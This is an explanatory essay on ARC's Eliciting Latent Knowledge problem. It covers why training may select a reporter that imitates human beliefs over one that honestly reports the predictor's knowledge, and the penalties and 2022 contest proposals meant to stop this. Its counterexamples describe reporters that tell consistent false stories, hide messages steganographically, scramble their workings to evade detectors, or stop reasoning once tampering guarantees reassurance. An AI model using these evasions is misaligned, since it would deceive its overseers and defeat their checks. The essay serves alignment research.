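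Suppose there are five kinds of object, a pattern takes one bit per cell, and people's rules take 5,000 bits plus a few more to state each object's size. These numbers are invented, but they show how the comparison changes:

| Cells in each object | Translator's patterns | Simulator's rules |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 bits | about 5,030 bits |
| 1,010 | 5,050 bits | about 5,050 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 bits | about 5,100 bits |

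With large enough objects, the simulator may be faster than the translator as well as shorter. To find an object, the translator has to check every cell in the object's pattern. Christiano and colleagues assume that people's observations become coarser as the objects get larger, so the work of human inference grows more slowly than the translator's.

This is only a theoretical argument that the reversal is possible. The listed objects have between 3 and 13 cells, so the translator would probably be shorter for them. A large, repetitive pattern could also have a short description. And if the predictor already stored the pattern, perhaps because it had to account for how common such spaceships are, the translator might reuse it. The example also involves a predictor that works at a lower level than people do, which is the kind of mismatch that ARC thought unlikely and comparatively easy. Still,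 the right translation exists in this example and everyone can say what it is, yet a preference for short programs can select the imitator.

### Taking away the ordinary faults

A training bug would be something the trainers could fix without changing what they were trying to do. Wrong labels are the obvious candidate, but even with perfect labels, the honest reporter would score only as well as the human simulator.

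Too little training data would be a different fault. In the Game of Life example, an Active region emits an object called an E on only 0.1 per cent of steps. If no training question involves an E, a translator with the wrong pattern for it will score perfectly, but a few examples with an E will expose the mistake. The human simulator gives the right answer about every object whenever people can tell what happened, so even a billion more examples of that kind would not expose it.

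The optimiser might also have failed to find the best reporter. We can rule this out by imagining replacing gradient descent with an exhaustive search that always returns the shortest program consistent with the labels. If the objects in the world are large enough, this search returns the simulator. A less reliable search might happen to find the translator, so better optimisation can make the result worse.

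Finally, scheming doesn't explain the failure. A scheming model deceives its trainers to pursue a goal of its own, and the simulator in the Game of Life has no goals. It never checks for the cell pattern of a D, so it isn't hiding something it has detected. The predictor's probabilities contain the information that the D is missing, but the simulator doesn't use it.

### Mismatch or underdetermination?

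Even with all these faults removed, the trainers want a translation but can score only answers. This suggests that the real cause is underdetermination. The labels settle the answers to some questions, and many reporters give those answers but give different answers to everything else. An ontology mismatch would then be only one possible reason that training produces the wrong reporter.

This is a strong objection, because the tie between the two reporters doesn't depend on a mismatch. Even if the predictor had exactly the same variables as a person, a screen in front of the camera could still fool the person, and the simulator would still match every correct label. Christiano's earlier argument relied mainly on the AI already having a model of people, which makes imitating them easy. Friedl and colleagues later proved an impossibility theorem that assumes the AI and people share concepts,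 so it can't depend on a mismatch either.

But underdetermination alone doesn't explain the failure. Every finite set of examples is consistent with many models, yet machine learning often works because training tends to favour simple models, which often generalise well. ARC relied on this when it dismissed the reporter that says "banana" in 2022. A full explanation must include why the same preference for simple models wouldn't lead training to select the honest reporter.

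Ontology mismatch provides that explanation. If the predictor had a variable for every D, the translator could look up the answer and would be much shorter than a program containing all of people's rules. A preference for simplicity would then favour honesty, at least over a reporter that had to model people from scratch. When the predictor tracks only cells, the translator has to contain the patterns itself, and it loses this advantage if the patterns are large enough.

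ARC's diagnosis therefore fits what ARC considered the hardest version of the problem, in which the reporter can't reuse an existing model of people but imitating them is still easier than answering honestly. The diagnosis is too narrow to explain the failure in general, because a reporter that can reuse such a model may imitate people even if all the concepts match. Christiano and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by naming the whole problem ELK rather than ontology identification.

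### What a solution has to do

The formal statement of ELK starts from a model that someone could train without worrying about honesty, which Christiano and colleagues call the unaligned benchmark. It consists of an architecture M with parameters θ, a loss L, and an optimisation algorithm that finds parameters with a low loss. The loss might measure how badly M predicts videos or people's labels for images, or how little reward it earns by acting in the world.

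Solving ELK for this benchmark requires a modified architecture, M⁺, that takes the same inputs and produces the same outputs as M, but can then also answer a question Q in natural language. It also requires a training procedure that uses a similar amount of computation as training M. The procedure can train M⁺ from scratch with a different loss, or train M first and then fine-tune it to answer questions.

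The resulting model must run in about the same time as the original and do the original task about as well when nobody asks it anything. Without these conditions, a model too weak to know anything interesting would count as a solution. Most importantly, when the model gives an answer A, it must not unambiguously "know" that some other answer, A′, is better. A model can meet this condition and still be wrong, because an honest reporter repeats the predictor's mistakes.

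Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of "know", but they listed informal signs that, if all present, strongly suggest a model knew the better answer. We can apply the list to the earlier example of the theft behind a screen, where the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond, but the reporter answers "no" when asked whether there is a screen in front of the camera.

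| Sign that the model knows | How it applies to the screen |
|---|---|
| The question is plainly about something in the world | Either there is a screen in front of the camera or there isn't |
| The two answers are very different | One is "yes" and the other is "no" |
| The thing has observable effects that people roughly understand | People know that a screen can hide what is behind it |
| The model understands how people talk about it | It can predict what people say about screens, and answers correctly when people can tell that one is there |
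| Good performance depends on it | The best forecast would be different if there were no screen |
| Some part of the model's computation tracks it, and this improves the model's performance | An internal variable follows the screen and makes the forecasts more accurate |
| On this input, the model does much better than it would if its answer were true | With no screen, the camera would show an empty pedestal and the forecast would be wrong |

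The last two signs matter most because they connect the supposed knowledge to the model's success, which rules out a predictor that always forecasts a diamond.

A model might know something without showing all these signs, and nobody knows how to check for them in an arbitrary network. Even when all the signs are present, the builder may argue that the model didn't really know. Christiano and colleagues left such disputes to human judgement and did not really expect a formal definition until somebody had solved the problem. They thought human judgement was good enough for the time being because every approach they knew of failed in some case where there was little doubt about what the model knew.

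### Questions with clear answers

They also restricted the task to what they call narrow elicitation. The reporter only has to answer questions that people already understand and whose right answer would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. It doesn't have to teach people new concepts, and it can treat events they have no way to ask about as chance.

A question can be clear even when the AI and the person asking it use different concepts. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, and somebody asks it whether this is the same chair they were sitting on a minute ago. The AI may not think of a chair as a single lasting object, but it should still say yes. For the person, "the same chair" explains why the chair looks just as it did a minute ago. The explanation that nothing has happened to the chair would be plainly wrong if somebody had secretly replaced it with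 an identical one. It would also be wrong if somebody had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, even though people might disagree about whether it was still the same chair. Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to distinguish things that look normal because they are normal from things that look normal because somebody made them look that way.

In another of ARC's examples, the AI knows that viruses cause flu, but its overseers believe in miasma, or bad air. If ten people fall ill after a party, the AI should ideally say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people use the word for. If a terrorist poisoned everybody on the guest list, the AI should say that it wasn't miasma. But ARC would not accept a wrong answer about miasma as a counterexample, because the human theory isn't good enough to make the right answer clear.

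Narrow elicitation also leaves some strange events unreported. If tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "seven" when Alice asks for a random number, the reporter may attribute his answer to chance, as people would. But if the machines make him say "Paris" when she asks for the capital of France, the reporter would be plainly wrong to say that he answered "Paris" because he had learned it at school.

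After ARC announced the report, a commenter doubted that a question could have a clear answer if nobody could discover it. ARC admitted that it had no precise definition of ambiguity, but replied that such cases are easy to construct in simple imaginary universes. One example is the Game of Life, where the cells determine whether a D is present even if the counts never show it.

Another commenter raised a more serious difficulty. Whether something is "the same diamond" depends partly on how people model the world, and a system under pressure to find high-scoring plans may find the cases where the details of that model matter. Christiano and colleagues argue in their report that people don't need correct answers in such cases, because something has already gone wrong if a plan makes it unclear whether people are alive and healthy. Avoiding such plans is a reasonable aim, but a reporter could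 meet the narrow standard and still answer a borderline question with a confident "yes". The people choosing between plans would then need some other way to notice that the case was borderline.

### Models that learn and plan

Ontology identification also assumes a fairly orderly predictor. Christiano and colleagues thought, very tentatively, that ELK has one other main difficulty, which they call learned optimisation, where a trained model trains other models or searches for plans.

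A predictor might infer what kinds of objects a room contains, then train a small model to simulate those objects quickly. The small model would have latent knowledge of its own, and the predictor might build a different one for every input. No fixed translation would work for all of them, so the reporter would have to find a new one each time, which is itself a smaller ELK problem. Training might instead produce a reporter that builds a human simulator for each small model, an inner reporter fitted to the answers people would give.

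In another example, the predictor uses an inner model to decide what to do with pen and paper, or a calculating device, while forecasting. It might use them to run an algorithm that builds up further knowledge. The reporter would then have to extract information from both the inner model and the algorithm.

One of Christiano and colleagues' rough ideas was to use imitative generalisation, their earlier scheme for searching for a world model that people can use, to identify the inner learner and show it to people. People could then use whatever method had worked on the outer model on the inner learner too. That method would have to exist already, so they regarded ontology identification as the base case and worked on it first.

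Christiano had come to the problem from the other direction. He began with the fear that gradient descent might produce a capable agent with its own goals, which could lead it to scheme. He then looked for ways to learn what such an agent knows without training the agent itself. The most obvious obstacle was that people might be unable to use the agent's knowledge, or to tell whether its plans were dangerous, even if they had access to its model of the world.

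Christiano and colleagues called the two difficulties "genres of counterexamples" and did not think anybody could separate them precisely. They distrusted research that assumes a solution to one to work on the other, because important problems could fall between them. They had chosen to work on ontology identification first, but were unsure how much of the remaining difficulty of ELK it accounted for. It might be 50 per cent or 5 per cent, and they did not expect to find out until they understood the problem better.

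## Can training be made to prefer the honest reporter?

Even if two reporters give the same answers in training, the trainers can still compare how each one produces them. Christiano and colleagues looked for a regulariser, or penalty, that would be higher for the human simulator than for the direct translator. The impossibility theorem that Friedl and colleagues proved in 2026 does not rule this out, because it covers only feedback that depends on a model's behaviour.

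With a penalty, training minimises:

total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

λ is the weight on the penalty, and ARC's pseudocode sets it to 0.1. With perfect labels, both reporters have an answer loss of zero, so the one with the lower penalty has the lower total, however small λ is. But if λ is too large, the lowest total can go to a reporter that answers badly, such as a very short, fast program that always says "yes."

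Christiano and colleagues tried five penalties. They found a counterexample to each, but trusted some of these counterexamples much less than others.

### Short descriptions

The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people see the world, including their concepts and all the relationships between them. The translator only has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms. Those definitions should take less space, so an obvious approach is to penalise complexity. ARC's pseudocode measures complexity by summing the squares of the reporter's parameters. Early stopping, which ends training before the model has fitted every detail, might have a similar effect. Christiano and colleagues left the choice of measure open because they expected the same counterexample to defeat essentially all of them.

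They also considered training a separate reporter for one narrow kind of question, such as which locations contain diamonds. The translator would then need only a few definitions, while the simulator would still need its whole model of people. Even one trustworthy narrow reporter could help, because the trainers could require a general reporter to agree with it.

This penalty fails if the predictor is large enough. Suppose the predictor describes a room in terms of physical fields, and somebody asks how many people are there. The translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, rigid bodies and finally people. Each extra layer can make the translator longer, but the simulator stays the same length because it depends only on the human model. The Game of Life example showed that the translator can end up longer than the simulator in a world with exact rules. Asking only one kind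 of question doesn't prevent this, since a single definition can be longer than the whole human model.

In practice, the layers could not continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. But Christiano and colleagues thought that other mismatches could have the same effect, and that translation might already be complicated for existing networks.

### Fast answers

The simulator has to infer a whole situation from the video to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. The trainers could therefore penalise or limit the time a reporter takes. They would calculate this time from the reporter's architecture and input instead of using a clock, because gradient descent can work with such a calculation.

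This penalty on running time also seems to fail when the predictor is large. If the predictor's net has 10^13 nodes, the translator may have to read a great many of them, which takes a lot of computation even if each node takes little. But the simulator's running time, unlike its length, varies, because it does the best inference it can and harder cases take more work. The translator can reuse the inference the predictor has already done to forecast the video. Larger predictors do more of this inference, so the translator's advantage could grow along with its running time.

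Suppose the translator takes a million steps on every clip, while the simulator takes 100,000 steps on an easy clip and 100 million on a hard one. If one clip in a thousand is hard, the simulator averages about 200,000 steps, so a penalty on computation favors it over the translator. If one in fifty is hard, its average rises to about 2.1 million and the penalty favors the translator. These figures are invented, but they show how the result can depend on a small part of the training data.

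The counterexample therefore assumes that the inference needed in training is not too hard. Some inference in the human model is certainly hard, such as recovering an encrypted message, but that case doesn't favour the translator if the predictor can't recover the message either. The trainers need cases that the predictor has solved, that would take the simulator a long time, and that people can still label correctly. A human operator who knows the plan behind a clip might supply some of these cases. Translation also has to be an efficient way to save time, since a few shortcuts added to the simulator might save more.

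Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever dataset that met these conditions, and said this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones. They would also have welcomed a weaker result, in which the best reporter has to contain instructions for translating but is not always honest. They thought the hardest part might be finding any task for which translation is the best method.

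A preference for speed may also favour models that fail in new cases. The fastest way to answer a fixed set of questions may be to store the answers in a table, which is useless for new questions. A fast model of balls bouncing in a box might check only for collisions between balls that start near each other. It would work as long as the balls stayed near their starting places, and fail once they mixed. To discourage such models, the trainers can penalise length as well as time, but then training may not favour the translator, because it is long. Some balance between the two penalties might favour translation, but the trainers would need a way to find it.

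### Reading the predictor early

The predictor works out where the diamond is on the way to computing the forecast video, which is its last step, so the translator shouldn't need the finished video. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising a reporter for depending on "downstream" variables, those the predictor computes late.

The trainers let the reporter choose which of the predictor's internal values to read, and penalize it for all the computation that produced them. This is like attaching a reporter to every layer of a network and preferring the earliest one that works. A reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and repeating its work, so the trainers also penalize the reporter's own computation. ARC's pseudocode combines the two penalties by giving the reporter only the earlier footage, the actions, and the random numbers from which the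 predictor generated one possible course of events. The reporter has to compute everything else itself, so later variables take more computation and bring a larger penalty.

Suppose that ten minutes into an hour-long video, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and the screen rips at fifty minutes. If the predictor works through events in order, the translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor reaches the theft. The simulator has to wait much longer, because its answer depends on whether people will see a clue by the end of the video.

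In the counterexample, the same penalties work against the honest reporter. When reading later variables is penalized, a reporter does best to read gradually, look for arguments that the answer is already settled, and stop once it is sure enough. An honest reporter looks for an argument that the diamond will still be in the room. But people's beliefs are always correct in training, so an argument that they will believe the diamond is there serves just as well. A reporter that accepts either kind of argument can sometimes stop sooner than an honest one.

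A very competent robber might tamper with the camera so that it shows a safe diamond whatever happens, and carry out the theft only if nobody can detect it. When the tampering occurs, it is already clear that people won't believe the diamond was stolen, but not yet whether the robber will take it. The bad reporter stops reasoning at that point and says that the diamond is safe. The SmartVault could cause the same failure itself, because its planner might find that only this kind of tampering gets a reassuring answer.

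This reporter can translate honestly in many cases and go wrong only when the shortcut applies. It still has to contain instructions for translating, so it comes close to the weaker result that Christiano and colleagues hoped for. Several entrants in their 2022 contest proposed variations on the penalty, but ARC found that letting the reporter choose what to read led to almost exactly the same counterexample.

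*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) gives some support to the idea of reading a model early. It studied language models that answered truthfully when a prompt mentioned Alice but gave different answers when it mentioned Bob. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and reported results for what they called the earliest informative layer. Probes trained on Alice's answers kept giving those answers in prompts about Bob, even though the models' outputs did not. They still did this to a significant extent on hard questions when trained only on easy ones. This suggests that the models represented the truth separately from what they were going to output. But the experiment did not train a reporter under ARC's penalty or include the robber's situation, in which people's beliefs become predictable before the facts do.

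### Fitting only one predictor

A translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might check for a diamond in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal. If somebody rearranges the predictor's net, those nodes may mean something else and the translator will produce gibberish. The simulator only needs to find the videos, so it works with any predictor that represents them in the same way. Christiano and colleagues proposed penalising a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works well with, in addition to its length or running time. "Works well" means roughly that its answers look plausible to a person who sees the predictions.

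Besides putting the simulator at a disadvantage, this makes sense because a predictor and a translator together might have a shorter description than a predictor and a simulator. As in Christiano's two-stage proposal of 2021, parameters that answer questions can also help to describe the world model. Anybody who already knows how people see the world can learn a lot about the predictor from the translator.

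Nobody can count the compatible predictors directly, so the algorithm searches for a simple one. Starting from the real predictor, gradient descent looks for an alternative that still fits the reporter's answers but has smaller parameters. If both predictors fit the answers perfectly, the penalty is:

penalty = size of real predictor − size of simplest compatible predictor + size of reporter

The trainers have to keep updating the alternative predictor alongside the real one. Otherwise, the reporter could lower its penalty by learning to make the search for an alternative difficult. The test of fit also has to cover how likely one event is given another. Without this, the simplest compatible predictor would be one that is certain nothing interesting will ever happen.

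ARC's counterexample is a simulator that stores a description of the real predictor. Before each answer, it compares a randomly chosen part of the predictor with this description, and it gives a nonsense answer if they differ. Almost no other predictor is compatible with this reporter, and the check takes very little time. Storing the description adds little to the reporter's complexity if the predictor is simple.

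The table uses invented sizes to compare a complicated predictor with a simple one. The translator has a size of 300 in both cases, and the basic simulator has a size of 100.

| Reporter | Penalty with a predictor of size 1,000 | Penalty with a predictor of size 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 1,000 − 900 + 300 = 400 | 20 − 18 + 300 = 302 |
| Simulator | 1,000 − 50 + 100 = 1,050 | 20 − 5 + 100 = 115 |
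| Simulator that memorises the predictor | 1,000 − 1,000 + 1,100 = 1,100 | 20 − 20 + 120 = 120 |
| Simulator that checks only the predictor's size | 1,000 − 1,000 + 101 = 101 | 20 − 20 + 101 = 101 |

The translator easily beats the first two simulators when the predictor is complicated. When the predictor is simple, even a perfect match between translator and predictor saves at most 20, which doesn't make up for the translator's extra length. ARC's example of a simple predictor is a low-level model of physics, which can have an enormous number of nodes but apply the same few laws to all of them.

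Such a predictor may not be so simple, because it also needs to know how the atoms are likely to be arranged at the start, including which arrangements make up people. This involves everything it knows about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would help the translator, since the simulator can use the same information, but they did not consider the matter completely settled.

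The last row of the table shows an easier way to cheat, found in later analysis of ARC's formula. This simulator stores only the size of the real predictor and outputs nonsense when it receives a smaller one. The search then can't find a smaller compatible predictor, so the simulator gets a low penalty however complicated the real predictor is. The formula is at fault because a predictor's size reveals very little else about it. A better formula would measure how far the reporter narrows down the choice of predictor, which was the original idea. Two contest entries strengthened the penalty by also penalising reporters that could easily be changed to work with other predictors. ARC replied that training could produce a simulator whose workings are too scrambled to adapt.

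### Telling the same story twice

The human simulator processes each input separately, so a person who compares its answers to many inputs might notice something odd even if each answer looks reasonable. For example, tampering might occur in two situations with almost the same actions and footage, but be obvious in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that one, it may be reporting what people can detect.

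Christiano and colleagues also gave a numerical example. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. Over a range of situations, the vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the theft and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. Some of its action sequences repeatedly access one memory location, which can corrupt nearby memory and help disable the camera. The predictor accounts for this and puts the chance of tampering at 49 per cent for these sequences. People can see the repeated access but don't know what it can do, so their estimate stays at 1 per cent.

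In the predictor's forecast for these sequences, the diamond appears safe about half the time. The simulator explains this forecast as a person would, treating a successful defence and tampering as equally likely, so it reports each about 25 per cent of the time. It hardly ever reports both, because either one is enough to explain the picture, whereas unrelated events with these probabilities would occur together about 6 per cent of the time. The translator reports tampering 49 per cent of the time, a successful defence 1 per cent, and both about 0.5 per cent, the rate we would expect if the two were unrelated.

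The simulator's answers therefore have a strong negative correlation that comes from human inference, not from the vault. To penalise this, the trainers ask the reporter the same questions about many situations, tally the answers, and have a person judge how implausible the pattern is. The real events might also be negatively correlated, perhaps because the vault has the resources to do only one of them, but the simulator's correlation would still be stronger than the translator's.

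To avoid such patterns, a bad reporter has to compute how its answer will fit with its answers to other inputs. If the trainers choose the inputs at random, the reporter can't predict which ones will matter, and the number of possibilities is exponentially large. Answering honestly might then take the least computation.

Christiano and colleagues compared this with a result in complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. In this result, a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. To work out the most convincing thing to say, a single prover needs only polynomial space, which is memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. So a single prover can't convince the verifier of any claim that is impossible to verify in polynomial space.

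If two provers can't communicate, the verifier can ask them different questions and compare their answers. Neither prover knows what the other was asked, so to lie, they need a story that stays consistent whatever the verifier asks each of them. Finding such a story is generally impossible even in exponential time. The verifier can therefore check a much broader class of claims, for which honesty is the provers' best policy.

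In training, the same reporter plays both provers when it answers questions about different inputs. The hardest part is designing questions that reliably expose a false story. Complexity theorists can do this for their provers, but nobody knows how to do it for the vault.

ARC's counterexample is a reporter that learns to look consistent. It starts with the simulator's beliefs and searches for pairs of events, such as tampering and a successful defence, whose correlation would expose it. It then changes its answers to counteract that correlation while still fitting the video. It might even look more consistent than the translator, because people's expectations contain systematic errors that honest answers will sometimes violate. Christiano and colleagues had very little idea whether this counterexample defeated the approach.

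They suspected that some way to cheat always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to identify the truth. In practice, people also choose between consistent stories using other preferences, such as favoring simple models that have worked before.

Cheating also has to take less computation than translating. Most of the computation for cheating involves only the human model, so it doesn't grow with the predictor. But the reporter also needs to know whether people expect the diamond to appear safe too often or too rarely, and learning this seems to require running the predictor on many inputs. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reporter might be able to use a model of intermediate size instead. If the human model has size N and the predictor has size 10^12 × N, a model of size 2N might reveal enough of people's mistakes, and the reporter could run it many times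 with less computation than translating takes. They called their argument "very far from watertight" and thought that some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a related penalty. Its predictor has to state the latent variables it relies on in natural language, and training penalises it for giving them inconsistent probabilities. The statements also have to help it make accurate predictions. The paper argues that a rationale that looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion must break the consistency rules. ARC's cheating reporter is a reason to doubt this, since it tells a false story that passes the consistency checks. Requiring the statements to improve predictions may make such a story harder to maintain. The paper claims only a partial answer to ELK, because the method covers only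 knowledge that the model can put into words, and the model may be unable to do that in the messy mismatches that worried ARC most.

### Whether anything fundamental stands in the way

Christiano and colleagues first thought the core of the problem was finding any loss function that favors the translator over the simulator. By the end of this work, they believed several of their techniques could do this in the simplest version of the counterexample. They were no longer sure that there was a fundamental difficulty, rather than many technical difficulties with particular approaches. If there was one, they thought nobody had yet produced a counterexample that cleanly captured it, and that doing so would be major progress. Christiano put the chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent.

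This optimism is easier to justify for some penalties than for others. A preference for short reporters clearly fails when the predictor is large enough. The counterexamples about time and consistency depend on guesses about how little computation an imitator needs, and either guess could be wrong. Penalizing reporters that work with many predictors looked promising to them when the translator is much less complex than the predictor, which they thought was typical, although the version they wrote down would need repair. But doubts about a counterexample are not evidence that training would find the translator, and they had no general argument that it would.

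Christiano and colleagues were more excited about three further ideas, all less worked out. One applies when a bad reporter contains instructions for translating along with misleading shortcuts, as in the robber case. The trainers would find both the instructions and the shortcuts using imitative generalisation, the group's earlier scheme for searching for information that people can use. People could then answer with the instructions alone. The group thought it plausible, though less than 50 per cent likely, that better penalties would force typical bad reporters into this form.

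Another idea is to shorten the translator by leaving part of it out. The reporter could specify that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle, then search for an arrangement of quarks that fits, instead of containing a full definition of diamonds in terms of quarks. A few facts might be enough to identify diamonds, and the rest of what people know about them would serve as a check. This could help most when the predictor is simple, which is when penalizing reporters that work with many predictors fails. It is difficult to describe what the search should look for while ruling out the human simulator.

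Christiano and colleagues were most excited by the idea of examining why a reporter's answers are consistent, though they admitted it was vague. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. The translator's answers might fit this expectation because the predictor has one neuron for each fact and a strong connection between the two neurons. The simulator's answers fit it largely because the simulator searches for explanations that people would find consistent. If the trainers could identify such reasons, they could prefer reporters whose consistency comes from the predictor. Christiano and colleagues did not have a good definition of a reason or a settled way to use one.

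Christiano and colleagues also described what they would do if they were given a powerful AI and had little time to prepare. They would train many reporters with different data and combinations of penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training but fails elsewhere is most likely imitating people, so an alarming answer that people would not have given deserves attention even if only one reporter gives it. This reasoning fails if training rewards any reporter for sounding alarming or for disagreeing with the others. They thought the approach might plausibly work for ontology identification in practice, but would almost certainly fail for models large enough to train other models or search for plans internally.

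## What fixes were proposed after the report, and how did they fare?

ARC had found a counterexample to each of its own penalties, and in early 2022 it offered prizes for better ideas. To win, an entry had to handle every counterexample ARC had published so far, so that breaking it would take a new assumption about the world. ARC offered $5,000 for an entry that met this requirement, and up to $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered, if the proposal looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. It also gave four people between $1,000 and $5,000 for earlier proposals, and new entries had to handle the counterexamples to those as well.

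ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how much people's ideas would converge. It grouped about 90 per cent of the entries by the counterexamples that showed why they failed.

### Rewarding answers that vary

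When two situations produce the same video, the human simulator gives the same answers about both, but the direct translator can give different answers. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

ARC's counterexample is a reporter that treats the predictor's state as a random seed, a number that a program uses to make arbitrary choices. The reporter works out which stories a person would consider possible after watching the video, and how likely each would seem. It uses the seed to pick one, then answers every question as if that story were true.

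Suppose that 1,000 situations produce the same ambiguous video. The diamond is still there in 950 of them, but people who watch the video think this only 70 per cent likely. The human simulator gives the same answer every time, so its answers contain no information. The translator answers "yes" 950 times and "no" 50 times, or about 0.29 bits of information per answer. The reporter with the random seed answers "yes" about 700 times and "no" about 300 times, or 0.88 bits per answer. With these numbers, it earns about three times the translator's reward for variety, although its answers don't depend on whether the diamond is there. It also does well in training, because people label only the situations they are sure about, and in those the seed almost never changes its answer.

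### Making the answers useful

The most popular winning idea, with 16 winning entries on ARC's list, was to reward a reporter for helping another AI. In the most common version, a second model uses the reporter's answers to infer the predictor's internal activity. In others, it uses them to predict future observations or defend the sensors. Random answers contain a lot of information, but a second model with little computing power may be unable to work back from a randomly chosen story to the state that produced it. An honest description should help it straight away.

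A reporter can cheat by hiding messages in its answers (steganography). If it can phrase each of ten sentences in two ways without changing their meaning, its choice of wording can carry ten bits to the second model. When people don't know the answer to a question, it can also reply "yes" or "no" according to a private code. ARC thought a reporter could essentially always find ways to hide messages, so it gave only honourable mentions to entries that failed because of this.

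Better entries restricted the wording of the answers or required them to be consistent with one another, so the reporter could hide its message only in its choice of a whole believable story. ARC replied that some details, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, can vary without contradicting anything else. Even if the trainers avoid asking about the moon, the footage leaves many other details open wherever tampering is plausible. One of these is whether tampering has occurred, and the reporter may use its answer to that question to carry part of the message. This counterexample assumes that the reporter can find an efficient code. ARC considered that a substantial extra assumption and awarded prizes to the entries it could counter only by making it.

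### Keeping people out of the reporter

Other entrants tried to keep the reporter from predicting what people will believe. In one version, a separate model compresses the predictor's state into a short summary, which is all the reporter receives. The summary must contain enough information to answer a chosen set of questions, but the trainers penalise it if another model can use it to reconstruct the footage. Without the footage, the reporter should have difficulty predicting what a viewer would think.

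However, the model that writes the summary still has access to the predictor's full state, so it can simulate people itself. It calculates the probability a person would assign to each combination of answers, and gives the most likely combinations the shortest codes. A combination that a person would consider 50 per cent likely needs only one bit. Such a summary is shorter than one that would help an honest reporter, because it leaves out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people. It contains no information about the footage beyond what the answers imply, and it repeats people's mistakes.

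ARC was unsure whether a model could do this. The most obvious method considers every combination of answers, and 40 yes-or-no questions have about a trillion combinations (2^40). Shortcuts exist in some settings, but ARC had to assume that one would be available. In practice, ARC expected the best compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others, so the owner would still have to work out which answers to trust.

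Another approach is to look for signs that the reporter contains a model of people. One entrant's version, called mind-blindness, uses a separately trained human simulator and a detector that tries to predict the simulator's internal activity from the reporter's. The trainers reward the reporter for answering correctly and for making the detector fail. ARC's counterexample is a human simulator with scrambled workings. Many researchers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond what it does, and much simpler scrambling would defeat these entries. Training against a detector could even encourage scrambling, since a scrambled simulator would get the reward for having no model of people while still using one.

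### Borrowing a human model

A more ambitious proposal makes an honest description of the world useful to the predictor. Partway through its forecast, the predictor has to translate its state into human terms and pass it to a model that reasons with human concepts. That model continues the forecast, then returns the result for the predictor to finish. An honest translation lets the predictor benefit from the human model's work. But a predictor that only simulates what people would infer from the footage has already done that work, so it gains nothing from the handover. One entrant suggested choosing the moment of the handover at random, so that the translating part would have no information about whether the human model would use its description to continue the forecast or to answer a question.

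ARC replied that there may be better ways to use the human model than giving it a true description of the world. The predictor could describe an imaginary room with a computer running a calculation that the predictor needs, whose result determines what happens next. The human model would work on the calculation, and its beliefs would have almost no connection with the real world.

The entrant also accepted a counterexample in which the predictor sends footage from extra, imaginary cameras to the human model. In training, this footage is accurate and helps with the forecast. But some plans would fool the imaginary cameras as well as the real ones, and the human model would then report that the diamond was safe.

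### Relying on gradual change

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that reporters should be continuous. Suppose a robber tries ten times to steal the diamond from behind a screen. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and that time halves with each later attempt. By the tenth, it goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames of video. The translator gives very similar answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the simulator reports a theft on each of the first nine attempts and a safe diamond on the tenth.

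The trainers could penalise such jumps if they knew when the world had changed only a little. They can measure how much the predictor's state has changed, but that may be a poor guide to how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its state but can completely change what it believes about the world. ARC had not found a definition of continuity that reliably favours the translator.

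Three other winning entries proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, with a reporter for each. Training would penalise only the changes from one reporter to the next. The first predictor may be so simple that translation is the easiest way to answer questions, and small updates might then keep the later reporters honest.

The plan can fail when a predictor starts modelling the world in a fundamentally different way. In the Game of Life, for example, it might track individual cells instead of the objects they form. Even if the predictor gives the new method little weight at first, an honest reporter needs a new translation for it, and adding a human simulator for facts represented that way may be easier. The reporter could then answer honestly or imitate a human depending on how the predictor represents a fact.

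Abram Demski's winning entry tests a reporter by changing the predictor's state until one answer changes, then rerunning the rest of the computation. People judge whether the reporter's other answers make sense after the change. A bad reporter can pass by monitoring one part of the state and, if somebody alters that part, treating the alteration as a coded description of an imaginary case and answering as a person would in that case.

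Some entrants wanted to avoid these difficulties by training in simulations, where the trainers always know the truth. ARC doubted that anybody could build simulations that were varied and realistic enough. An AI could learn to simulate the world instead, but the trainers would then need to find out what the simulator knew, which is the original problem.

A prize therefore meant only that ARC had to assume something new to break the entry. Several of these assumptions might be false in real networks, and the compression proposal seems to make cheating much harder. After the contest, ARC thought it had mostly ruled out an easy solution but had not found a fundamental obstacle. It put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at about one in three.

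### Asking for the usual reason

By November 2022, ARC was working almost entirely on a different approach, which Christiano described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). It developed from the idea that had excited the group most in 2021, that of examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. The new approach is to check whether the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond for the usual reason, rather than to train a reporter to say where the diamond is.

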